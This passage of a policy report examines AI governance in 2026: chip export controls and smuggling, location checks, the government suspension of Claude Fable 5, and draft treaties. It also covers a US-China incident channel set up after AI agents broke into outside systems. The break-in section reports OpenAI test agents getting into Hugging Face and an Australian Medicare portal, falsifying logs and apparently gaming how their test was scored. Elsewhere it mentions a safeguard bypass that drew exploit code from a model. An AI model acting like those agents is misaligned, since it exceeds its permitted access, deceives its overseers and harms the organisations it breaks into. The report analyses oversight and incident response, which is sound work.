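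Data centres that share work count together, so a company cannot avoid the rule by dividing a job among connected sites. Operators that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content to users are exempt. BIS also began to require licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of smuggling. American companies can report their shipments every month instead of obtaining these licences. The same rule formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after the government stopped defending it.

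Lawyers are unsure whether BIS has the authority to do all this. The agency previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one.

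### Smuggling and other leaks

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is indisputable that smugglers divert AI chips to China, but that the exact volume is unknown. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates the volume at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. On the conversion used earlier, that is about 1.5 million H100s. Used together, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in two days.

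Some of the evidence comes from trade statistics. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was sent. If a server goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia, China counts it as an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China. The figures include ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but the servers that came through Indonesia and Malaysia had an average price of $350,000 to $450,000. Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much.

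They value the trade visible in these statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026. If an eight-chip server costs $400,000, that would buy about 220,000 chips, far fewer than 1.5 million but still enough for two sites of 100,000 chips. The larger figure presumably includes earlier years and other routes, and it relies partly on private data, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that in March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. American authorities also spent more than two years investigating whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was sending chips to China. They blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026, about seventeen months after Nvidia says it stopped supplying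 the company. These delays are short by the standards of arms control but much longer than a training run.

Much of China's supply was legal. According to licensing data released by a congressional committee, the Trump administration approved the sale of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. They may not all have arrived, and Eastland reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China. Remote access supplied another 24 per cent of China's AI computing power, according to a think-tank estimate in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

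China also makes its own chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators there in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article against further controls. So the US government approved more chips for China in six months than Huawei shipped in a similar period, even before adjusting for performance.

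The controls have had so many exceptions that it is difficult to say whether they have held Chinese AI back. If Chinese models are behind, the reason could be a shortage of chips, less money or less experience. If they are catching up, this doesn't show that a strict ban would fail, because the United States has not maintained one.

### Checking where a chip is

BIS could detect smuggling sooner if chips reported their location. In the most promising method, described earlier, servers at known locations send signals to a chip and time its replies. CSET prefers this to inventories, video inspections and asking owners to mail chips back for examination. It concludes that such a system would be affordable, though not cheap, and would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. But it warns that the system's shortcomings have received too little attention.

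A chip that does not respond to a location check might be in China, or it might be broken or switched off, so CSET wants physical inspections to follow up such leads. Location checks also do not solve the problem of remote access, because a chip that responds from the right building in Malaysia may be used by a customer in Beijing.

CSET recommends some centralisation. It says one organisation should know where every chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner, and a certified third party should run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. A compute cap could use a similar system, but China would be very unlikely to accept a third party chosen by BIS. An international staff would be the obvious alternative and could do this job without any power to judge or punish.

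The Chip Security Act, another bill in Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify whether they had been diverted. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. But it had already built optional location software for customers, and on 30 November it said specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to use software that can locate its chips for government audits.

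The bill leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department, and periodic inspections alone could satisfy the requirement. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first. New START's short-notice visits avoided this problem. The version Rehman examined also gives the department up to a year after the law passes to impose the requirement.

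By 4 December 2026 the leaders of both houses of Congress had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act, the Match Act and the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips from the generation after the H200 for at least 18 months. None of the three was law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

### The suspension of Fable 5

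In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to finished AI models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States, where export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner as an export. DW reported that the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

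According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted because of a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says it tested weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and they could do the same things. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, but if it is right, the order denied foreigners something they could already get from China.

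The government soon indicated how Anthropic could get the order lifted. According to InfoQ (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the government hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue and that Fable could return to general release. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though the filter also blocks more harmless requests. It promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, and computing power for testing. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

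The government intervened three days after the release and settled the matter eighteen days later. No treaty body described so far has moved that quickly. The government had useful information from one American company and legal power over another, so it did not need inspectors or allies. The same order would have had no effect on a Chinese developer.

The United States decided that there was a problem and when Anthropic had fixed it, with no agreed standard for either decision. Anthropic complains that governments have no common measure of how serious such a bypass is. Foreign customers lost access even though they had broken no rules, and their governments had no say.

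A future suspension would probably be just as improvised. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights would have given the government a standing rule to apply, but the November 2026 rule removed that control, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### Keeping a rival behind or enforcing a limit

The chip controls are meant to preserve an American lead. The stated purpose of the conditions in the January 2026 rule is to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Such a policy gives China no reason to accept a compute cap, because the restrictions would remain whether or not China complied.

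Suppose that access to advanced chips is worth 8 to a state, and that breaking a cap is worth 5, which it keeps even if others find out. If suppliers refuse to sell to it in any case, it has nothing to lose by cheating. If they sell to it until they discover a violation, which happens with probability p, discovery costs it 8. By the earlier penalty formula, this deters cheating when

8p ≥ 5, that is, when p ≥ 62.5 per cent.

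So the same chips can be a strong incentive, but only if the state can expect to receive them when it complies. That would require at least three changes to the current controls.

First, the states that control chip exports would have to accept the limit themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that tracks every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site, blocks transfers anywhere else and halts production at any factory that cannot be tracked. American data centres would have to be among the monitored sites. American companies currently get exemptions, and China has no means of checking what they install. An agreement would have to give China access to the delivery records, directly or through an international staff.

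The parties would also have to agree in advance on what triggers a refusal to sell. BIS can now change its rules without public notice or comment, and it often does. In July 2026 it gave the United Arab Emirates more favourable treatment, according to BIS (2026), but by November the country again needed a licence for advanced chips, except in deals between approved companies. In November 2025 BIS suspended for a year a rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earths. A government whose access to chips also depends on trade talks can reasonably doubt that good behaviour will protect that access. Triggers under a compute cap could include an undeclared data centre above 10 MW, a refusal to admit inspectors or too many unexplained chip-hours. Someone other than the American government would have to judge whether a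 trigger had occurred.

A state that has broken the limit needs a way to regain its supply of chips. In the Fable 5 case, the company could do so by fixing a particular fault and accepting more testing. A state that broke a compute cap might have to shut down the site, destroy the model, as far as anyone can verify that, and admit inspectors for a period. Suppliers could then resume sales in small batches, since they cannot recall delivered chips.

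A single veto can block penalties in the UN Security Council, whereas a single refusal to sell can be enough to stop a state that depends on every stage of the supply chain. If four governments each controlled a stage that the violator could not replace, and each had a 60 per cent chance of refusing to sell, the chance that at least one would refuse is

1 − 0.4⁴ = 97 per cent.

The real figure would be lower, because the four would respond to the same threats and incentives and because memory comes from companies in two countries. The same arithmetic also means one government could deny supplies to a state that had done nothing wrong, which is another reason to agree on triggers.

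But cutting off a violator's chip supply works slowly, because the violator keeps the chips it already has. If other states' computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, a violator with no new supply would after a year have a quarter of its former computing power relative to theirs. That is a serious punishment, but it would not stop a training run that had already begun.

### Whether denial builds rival suppliers

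An opinion article in Townhall argues that export controls can be self-defeating. In 1998 its author voted in Congress to put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles and fighter jets, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of the American rules. He thinks chip controls are now helping Huawei in the same way, with its sales growing while American companies lose their share of the Chinese market.

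The satellite example is a fair warning, but Huawei's growth is weaker evidence than it looks. Its shipments rose by up to 90 per cent in a year when the United States was relaxing its controls and approving the export of hundreds of thousands of chips to China. China might have supported its own chip industry anyway, to avoid depending on a rival for something so important. And while satellite buyers could turn to other manufacturers, only ASML makes EUV machines.

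A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei more customers, but a ban on chipmaking machines limits how many good chips Huawei can have manufactured. The objection is therefore stronger against the chip controls than against the Match Act, though in the long run a ban on machines also gives China a reason to develop its own.

The growth of a rival supply chain matters for a compute cap even if the controls did not cause it. In the example above, the threat works because access to foreign chips is worth 8. If domestic production reduced that value to 4, the threat could not deter a violation worth 5 even if detection were certain. Conditional access would give China less reason to replace foreign suppliers, but a government that has already been cut off once will probably keep its own factories as insurance. An agreement would then have to track the chips from those factories too, and China would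 have to consent to inspections because American export law cannot impose them.

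## The AI agent break-ins of 2026: who was told and who acted

Chip controls and inspections are of little use once an AI system is doing damage. Someone then has to notice the damage, stop the system and warn anyone who may be affected. In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the computers of an American company and an Australian government service. The two cases are an early test of how such a response works when no international body is responsible for it.

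### Two break-ins

From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nearly 700 agents took part, and they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting relayed by the American broadcaster VOA. An OpenAI agent had already got into a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but OpenAI found out about it later.

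| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| June | An OpenAI agent gets into the Medicare portal |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| August | OpenAI learns of the Medicare access |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside organisations publish reports on the Hugging Face attack |
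| 10 September | OpenAI tells the Australian government about the Medicare access |

The July dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's account of it. By those dates, the victim disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI connected it with its own test. OpenAI moved to contain the agents a week after the attack ended. A nine-day detection lag is very short by the standards of arms control, but this attack lasted only three days.

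Australia waited much longer. It was notified 72 to 101 days after the break-in, depending on when in June the break-in happened. OpenAI knew about it for at least 10 of those days and perhaps as many as 40. The Australian government could have used that time to check what the agent had reached, although a company needs some time to confirm what its software did, and a false alarm to a foreign government would be embarrassing.

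The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack were METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. This makes a deliberate attack by OpenAI or the American government much less plausible. But METR published this finding more than six weeks after the attack began, and it presumably depended on OpenAI for access to the evidence, as the testing institutes do for access to models.

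OpenAI imposed the most immediate penalty on itself. In August it said it had paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September Senator Josh Hawley began investigating the company. The companies that signed the White House accord, including OpenAI, have until 31 December to hire an outside auditor, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*.

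### Who had to tell whom

It is hard to find a law that clearly required OpenAI to warn either victim. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest to a general reporting duty. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the Hugging Face attack counted as such an incident, OpenAI had to report it by 4 August.

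It is debatable whether the incident met the law's definition. Most of that definition requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has caused harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception greatly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could dispute whether agents that falsify logs during a hacking test meet those conditions. A report would have gone to California, not to Hugging Face or Australia.

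The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay. "Serious" again means something like death, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure or major property damage. The Act's exemption for testing before release might also apply.

Australian privacy law, by contrast, requires an organisation that holds personal data to notify the privacy regulator and the people affected if a breach is likely to cause them serious harm. The duty falls on the agency that runs the portal, which may not know about the breach, while the company whose software got in may know and have no such duty. In October, the American task force announced that developers must report security incidents. This could help to close the gap, but only if the US government passes the warnings on to foreign victims, which no AI treaty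 obliges it to do.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

On 20 September, ten days after OpenAI notified Australia, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of it. They held their first AI dialogue at the same talks, under the mechanism they use for trade disputes, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026).

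Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and both governments published what they had agreed. The Chinese foreign ministry said the leaders would "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the White House's version was almost the same but used "super intelligence" throughout. Both governments have therefore confirmed the channel, which includes only the two of them.

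Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet on the channel doesn't define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each government would tell the other. Neither government has said publicly who will answer. In November, Bessent was still describing the channel as something the two countries were setting up, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

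Specialists interviewed by VOA disagree about the trigger. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects it to include an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Read literally, this would cover the attack on Hugging Face, an American company, but not the one on the Australian portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Neither of the summer's break-ins is known to have caused such harm.

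A low threshold would produce many more messages, including some that expose a company's weaknesses to a rival. With a high threshold, officials might hear nothing until a hospital had closed. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson suggests basing urgency on the target, so that an incident affecting nuclear command systems would quickly reach both leaders. This seems sensible and would let technical staff handle ordinary cases.

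The governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Asked whether the bilateral dialogue was a sufficient framework, a Chinese spokesperson said that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). A narrow line for emergencies is compatible with both positions, which may be why the two governments could agree on one.

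### The November meetings

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He didn't say what these would be or when the governments would negotiate them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

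Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks includes this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying only that the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Even good inspectors would find it difficult to verify a promise that one side described on television and the other described more vaguely.

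The officials could have settled the details of the channel at their AI dialogue, which was a separate meeting. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the governments had confirmed the dialogue for 27 November. Neither government appears to have published a result, and it is unclear whether the meeting took place.

Because the channel is part of the trade talks, a dispute over tariffs or chips might lead either government to stop answering, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. China has cut communication before, suspending a hotline with the United States in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the countries agreed to restore it, but they have made limited use of it since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and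 3 November to discuss better crisis communication, so a military line may eventually serve as a backup.

### The hotline and the Chernobyl convention

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, one of Khrushchev's most important letters took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington and be translated, which gave American and Soviet leaders good reason to want a direct line. In June 1963, the two countries signed a memorandum creating a link between teleprinters, which send text, because written messages leave less room for misunderstanding than speech. The link was for use "in time of emergency", which the memorandum did not define.

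The lack of a definition did little harm. During the Six-Day War in June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leaders what the aircraft were for. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, writes that if American AI agents got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington would give Beijing a similar assurance that this was not a deliberate attack.

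In 1971 the superpowers also promised to notify each other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. They still needed no international staff, because only two governments had to understand each other.

The 1986 convention on early notification grew out of the Soviet Union's failure to warn other countries about the Chernobyl accident. The reactor exploded early on 26 April. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation on the morning of the 28th, and the Soviet government announced the accident only that evening. States adopted the convention five months later, which is very fast for a treaty. On the same day, they adopted a second convention on helping countries in a nuclear emergency.

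Under the notification convention, a state must warn, directly or through the IAEA, any country that an accident may affect. The table compares this with the other two arrangements.

| | 1963 hotline | 1986 convention | 2026 US-China channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who gets the warning | The other superpower | Countries that may be affected, and the IAEA | The other government |
| Trigger | An emergency, undefined | A release that may cross a border and matter for another country's safety | An AI incident, undefined |
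| Content | Whatever the leaders choose | Time, place, nature, probable cause, measurements and protective steps | Not announced |
| Contact points | Terminals in both capitals | Named national authorities and an IAEA office, always available | Not announced |
| Role of a shared body | None | Relays warnings and information | None |

The convention has weaknesses that an AI version might share. It exempts accidents with nuclear weapons, although states may report them voluntarily, and it has no penalty for failing to report. In autumn 2017 stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and no government told the IAEA of an accident. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility. Other countries could detect the ruthenium, but a company that finds out privately that its agents have copied data from a foreign server may be the only party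 that knows.

### When a warning is believable

A fast line also depends on what happens before anyone uses it. Say that an intrusion into China's electricity grid comes from an American AI company, and that Chinese officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that it is a deliberate attack. Washington then calls to say it was an accident. If an American government that had ordered an attack would make the same call 30 per cent of the time, and one faced with a real accident would learn of it and call in time in 70 per cent of cases, the chance of an attack falls to

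(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 10 per cent.

But if Washington seldom hears from its companies in time, and so warns of only 10 per cent of real accidents, the same formula gives 43 per cent. The call would then make Chinese officials more suspicious, because most real accidents would happen without one.

The July attack suggests this problem is realistic. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to identify its own agents, so it could not have explained the attack to the government during the first week. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents.

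Evidence would also help. If the caller could supply records that only 5 per cent of deliberate attackers could fake, and Washington reported 70 per cent of real accidents, the chance of an attack would fall to 2 per cent. Because logs can be falsified, companies would need to keep records that their agents cannot alter. An investigation like METR's could add credibility later, but it would have to take hours rather than weeks to help in a crisis.

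### What the scientists asked for

In October 2026 about 400 scientists signed a letter calling for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of AI incidents. Containment standards are rules for keeping AI systems away from computers they have no permission to use, particularly during tests. The United States and China had agreed on their channel a few weeks earlier, but a channel between two governments cannot provide the standards or the registry that the letter called for.

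A registry would be most useful to countries outside the channel. If OpenAI had registered the Hugging Face attack in July with details of how to recognise its agents' activity, other governments could have searched their own systems. Australia might have found the June break-in before OpenAI did. Without a shared body, countries would have to arrange such warnings in pairs, which would take 45 links for ten countries and 17,955 for 190. A single registry would need only one link per country.

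The registry would need common definitions, because its totals would mean nothing if one government reported every blocked login attempt and another reported only deaths. Nuclear regulators have used a common scale since 1990 that runs from minor deviations to major accidents such as Chernobyl. The network of AI testing institutes could draft a similar scale without new legal powers, but the scale would be of little use to the channel unless China took part.

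Aviation partly resolves the conflict between frank reporting and punishment. American pilots send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly. An AI registry could similarly withhold reports from whoever enforces a compute cap, except reports of deliberate violations. It would also have to limit who can see technical details, since a full account of how agents escaped a test would be useful to attackers.

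Even a well-designed registry will have gaps. Many members of the Biological Weapons Convention don't file the yearly reports expected of them, and governments would probably not report military AI incidents at all. But an incomplete registry can still be useful, so it doesn't need an inspectorate. Containment standards are more demanding because, although a shared body can write them, a regulator with access to the laboratory has to check that a company follows them. At present, that means a national government.

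The strongest reason to have some central staff is probably to help third countries. The United States and China can call on their own AI companies and intelligence agencies to find out what an agent has done. A small country that discovers a foreign agent in its hospital network may have no one who can identify the agent or persuade its developer to shut it down. A standing team could give technical help and keep contacts at the main companies, much as the IAEA arranges assistance after a nuclear accident.

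Washington and Beijing should be able to send each other urgent messages without going through that team. Another office would add delay and another chance of a leak, and neither government would want outsiders to read a message about its nuclear command systems. The team could receive a version of the message afterwards, so that countries in Australia's position do not have to wait for the developer to tell them.

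## Draft treaties on frontier AI: who inspects, who judges, who punishes

An incident team could pass on warnings but could not stop anyone from training a dangerous model. Several groups have drafted agreements meant to prevent that, and the drafts differ in how much of the inspecting, judging and punishing they assign to an international body.

The fullest text is MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It would ban artificial superintelligence, which MIRI defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A new International Superintelligence Agency, modelled on the OPCW, would implement the ban. All members would meet in a yearly conference, an Executive Council of 15 would take most decisions, and a Director-General would run the technical staff. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would sit on the Executive Council but have no veto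 there.

The treaty would cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and hand over their code, and the agency could refuse or pause a run. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared and monitored site. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

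*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, relies more on national regulators. It begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. Independent regulators in each country would license models above a compute threshold. They could stop a training run, prosecute individuals, or dissolve a company and auction its assets.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) takes a compute cap as given and focuses on how it should end. The table compares the three.

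| | MIRI | ControlAI's first phase | Finke |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute threshold | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, reports above 10²² | Licences above a threshold | A cap, with no figure |
| Inspecting body | The agency | National regulators | Left to other proposals |
| Voting rule | 8 of 15 Council members for a challenge inspection | Does not apply to national regulators | The parties must agree on when to relax the cap |
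| Judge of violations | Executive Council | National regulators | Not specified |
| Penalties | Council: extra monitoring, surrender of chips, calls for sanctions. Members: sabotage, seizure or military force | Shutdowns, loss of licences, prosecution, dissolution | Mainly loss of reputation |
| Duration and exit | Unlimited; 12 months' notice and surrender of large clusters | 20 years | 5 years, extendable by 2; 4 months' notice |

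National regulators can punish a company, but they have little power over a government that wants to break the limit itself. ControlAI deals with that problem mainly in a later phase.

American and Chinese security experts proposed much narrower rules in September. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) presents an American and a Chinese view of which uses of AI are acceptable in national security. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would also forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons. He wants a military hotline and a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments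 cannot use the same words for different levels of autonomy.

As The Straits Times describes them, these proposals include no compute threshold, inspection body or penalty. They restrict what armies do with AI rather than what developers build, so satellites and chip counts could not be used to check compliance. Neither government has publicly endorsed them.

### An undeclared cluster under the MIRI text

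Suppose a member of MIRI's treaty has 10,000 H100-equivalents in a warehouse it never declared. The case would go through seven steps, and a great power could interfere with each of them to protect itself or an ally.

1. Someone has to notice the site. The agency would have no intelligence service of its own and would depend on its members' satellites and spies, and on whistleblowers, to whom members must offer asylum. A great power that finds the site can keep quiet, either to protect its ally or to avoid revealing how it found out.
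2. A suspicious member asks the host for an explanation. The host must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer within five days. A great power could give an evasive answer or miss the deadline. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom The Straits Times quotes, says Chinese officials will not talk to Washington in a crisis until their leaders have agreed on a response, "which may take days if not longer".
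3. The Council decides whether to order a challenge inspection. It may spend a day seeking consensus before it votes, and eight members must then vote in favour. A great power could persuade eight members to withhold their votes. Keeping members away would be easier, because the Council needs ten members present and six absences would prevent a vote.
4. The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials may search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Both the host and the member that requested the inspection must approve the team. A great power could reject the inspectors, argue that a military site needs gentler methods, or simply keep the gate shut.
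5. The Council decides by majority whether the host has broken the treaty. The voting rules do not exclude the accused, and six absences would again be enough to prevent a decision.
6. The Council can demand the chips, impose extra monitoring or call for sanctions. A great power could keep the chips and refuse to impose sanctions on its ally. If another member appealed to the UN Security Council, a permanent member could veto action there.
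7. Any member with credible evidence may then take what MIRI calls Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to air strikes. The Council reviews these afterwards but does not have to authorise them. A great power therefore has no vote with which to stop them, but it can deter them if it has nuclear weapons.

If everyone met the deadlines, inspectors would enter the site about a week after the first question. On the assumptions used earlier, the site could pass the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days and reach about 2.4 × 10²⁴ by the end of the week. That is still less than the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. MIRI deliberately set the cap below the level at which it expects models to be dangerous, so a week's delay need not be a disaster, though months without detection could be.

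An undeclared cluster of this size is a violation in itself, as a new missile silo was under SALT, so the inspectors would not have to prove what the chips had computed. The owner could hide the training run by deleting the logs, but could not easily remove 10,000 chips in a day while officials searched the vehicles.

MIRI's draft treaty makes challenge inspections harder to start than the Chemical Weapons Convention does, although MIRI modelled them on the convention's. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. MIRI's draft requires a majority to vote for it, so an accused state needs much less support to avoid one. The convention's rule would suit MIRI's purpose better, particularly since states have been reluctant to request challenge inspections even under that rule.

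The draft thus centralises inspection and judgement but leaves the heaviest penalties to member states, while the agency could impose some lesser ones. It could pause a declared training run, order operators to switch off chips whose use it could not verify, and halt production at a chip factory it could not monitor. It could also refuse a transfer of chipmaking machines to a member that seemed likely to divert them or leave the treaty. These powers would work against a state that imports its chips, but only if the governments that host the factories obeyed the agency.

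### The clause on force

MIRI wants every member to agree in advance not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or retaliate against it. The United States or China seems unlikely to keep that promise after an air strike on its own territory. MIRI argues that governments will use force to protect themselves whatever a treaty provides, and that an explicit clause makes the threat clearer and allows limits on the force used. The attacker would have to name its target publicly and state the conditions for stopping. It could not use the operation to seize territory or change a government, and the Council could penalise it if the attack was unnecessary or disproportionate.

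These limits are useful, but the attacker would still be the first to judge its own evidence. A strong state could misjudge that evidence, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003, or use the clause as a pretext to attack a weaker rival.

The threat of force could also weaken inspections. MIRI wants members to gather their chips at fewer sites, partly because this makes the chips easier to destroy if a member keeps violating the treaty. It cites the plants at Natanz and Fordow, which Iran agreed to use as its only enrichment sites and which Israel and the United States later bombed. A government that remembers this might reasonably hesitate to declare all its sites, even if it did not plan to cheat.

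### Leaving the treaty

A member could leave MIRI's treaty on 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During that year it would have to send its large clusters and chipmaking machines abroad or make them permanently unusable. Other members could still use force against it after it left.

These terms would bind a small state fairly well, but a great power could announce its departure and keep its chips. MIRI therefore mentions some stronger measures. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's data centres. New chips could require regular approval from several governments to keep working, or states could put important data centres in third countries that could confiscate them.

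A kill switch would let a rival punish a violator without a council vote or an air strike, so it is a serious alternative to a central authority. But each government would have to trust the other not to use the switch in a trade dispute and to protect it from hackers. The draft does not include kill switches.

Finke instead asks how a limit should end if it succeeds. Finke reviews agreements including START, the NPT, the ABM Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and finds that none specifies conditions that would show it was no longer needed. Their exit clauses mainly cover states that want to leave early. An AI limit needs better terms because states would give up large economic benefits for as long as it lasted.

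Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing a cap by four standards, in order of importance: whether they track the real risk, how much sovereignty they leave to states, whether states can verify them, and whether they have worked before. Several obvious conditions do badly:

- A fixed date is easy to verify, but it says nothing about whether AI has become safer. Companies could also spend the last year preparing to resume.
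- A period without serious AI incidents would be weak evidence, because models kept small by the cap may behave better than larger ones. Someone who wanted the cap to continue could also cause an incident deliberately.
- A council of experts could declare the risk acceptable, but governments might not accept its priorities. One might worry most about rogue AI and another about unemployment.
- A technical test may be too easy. In one trial, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a protected model, and none got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

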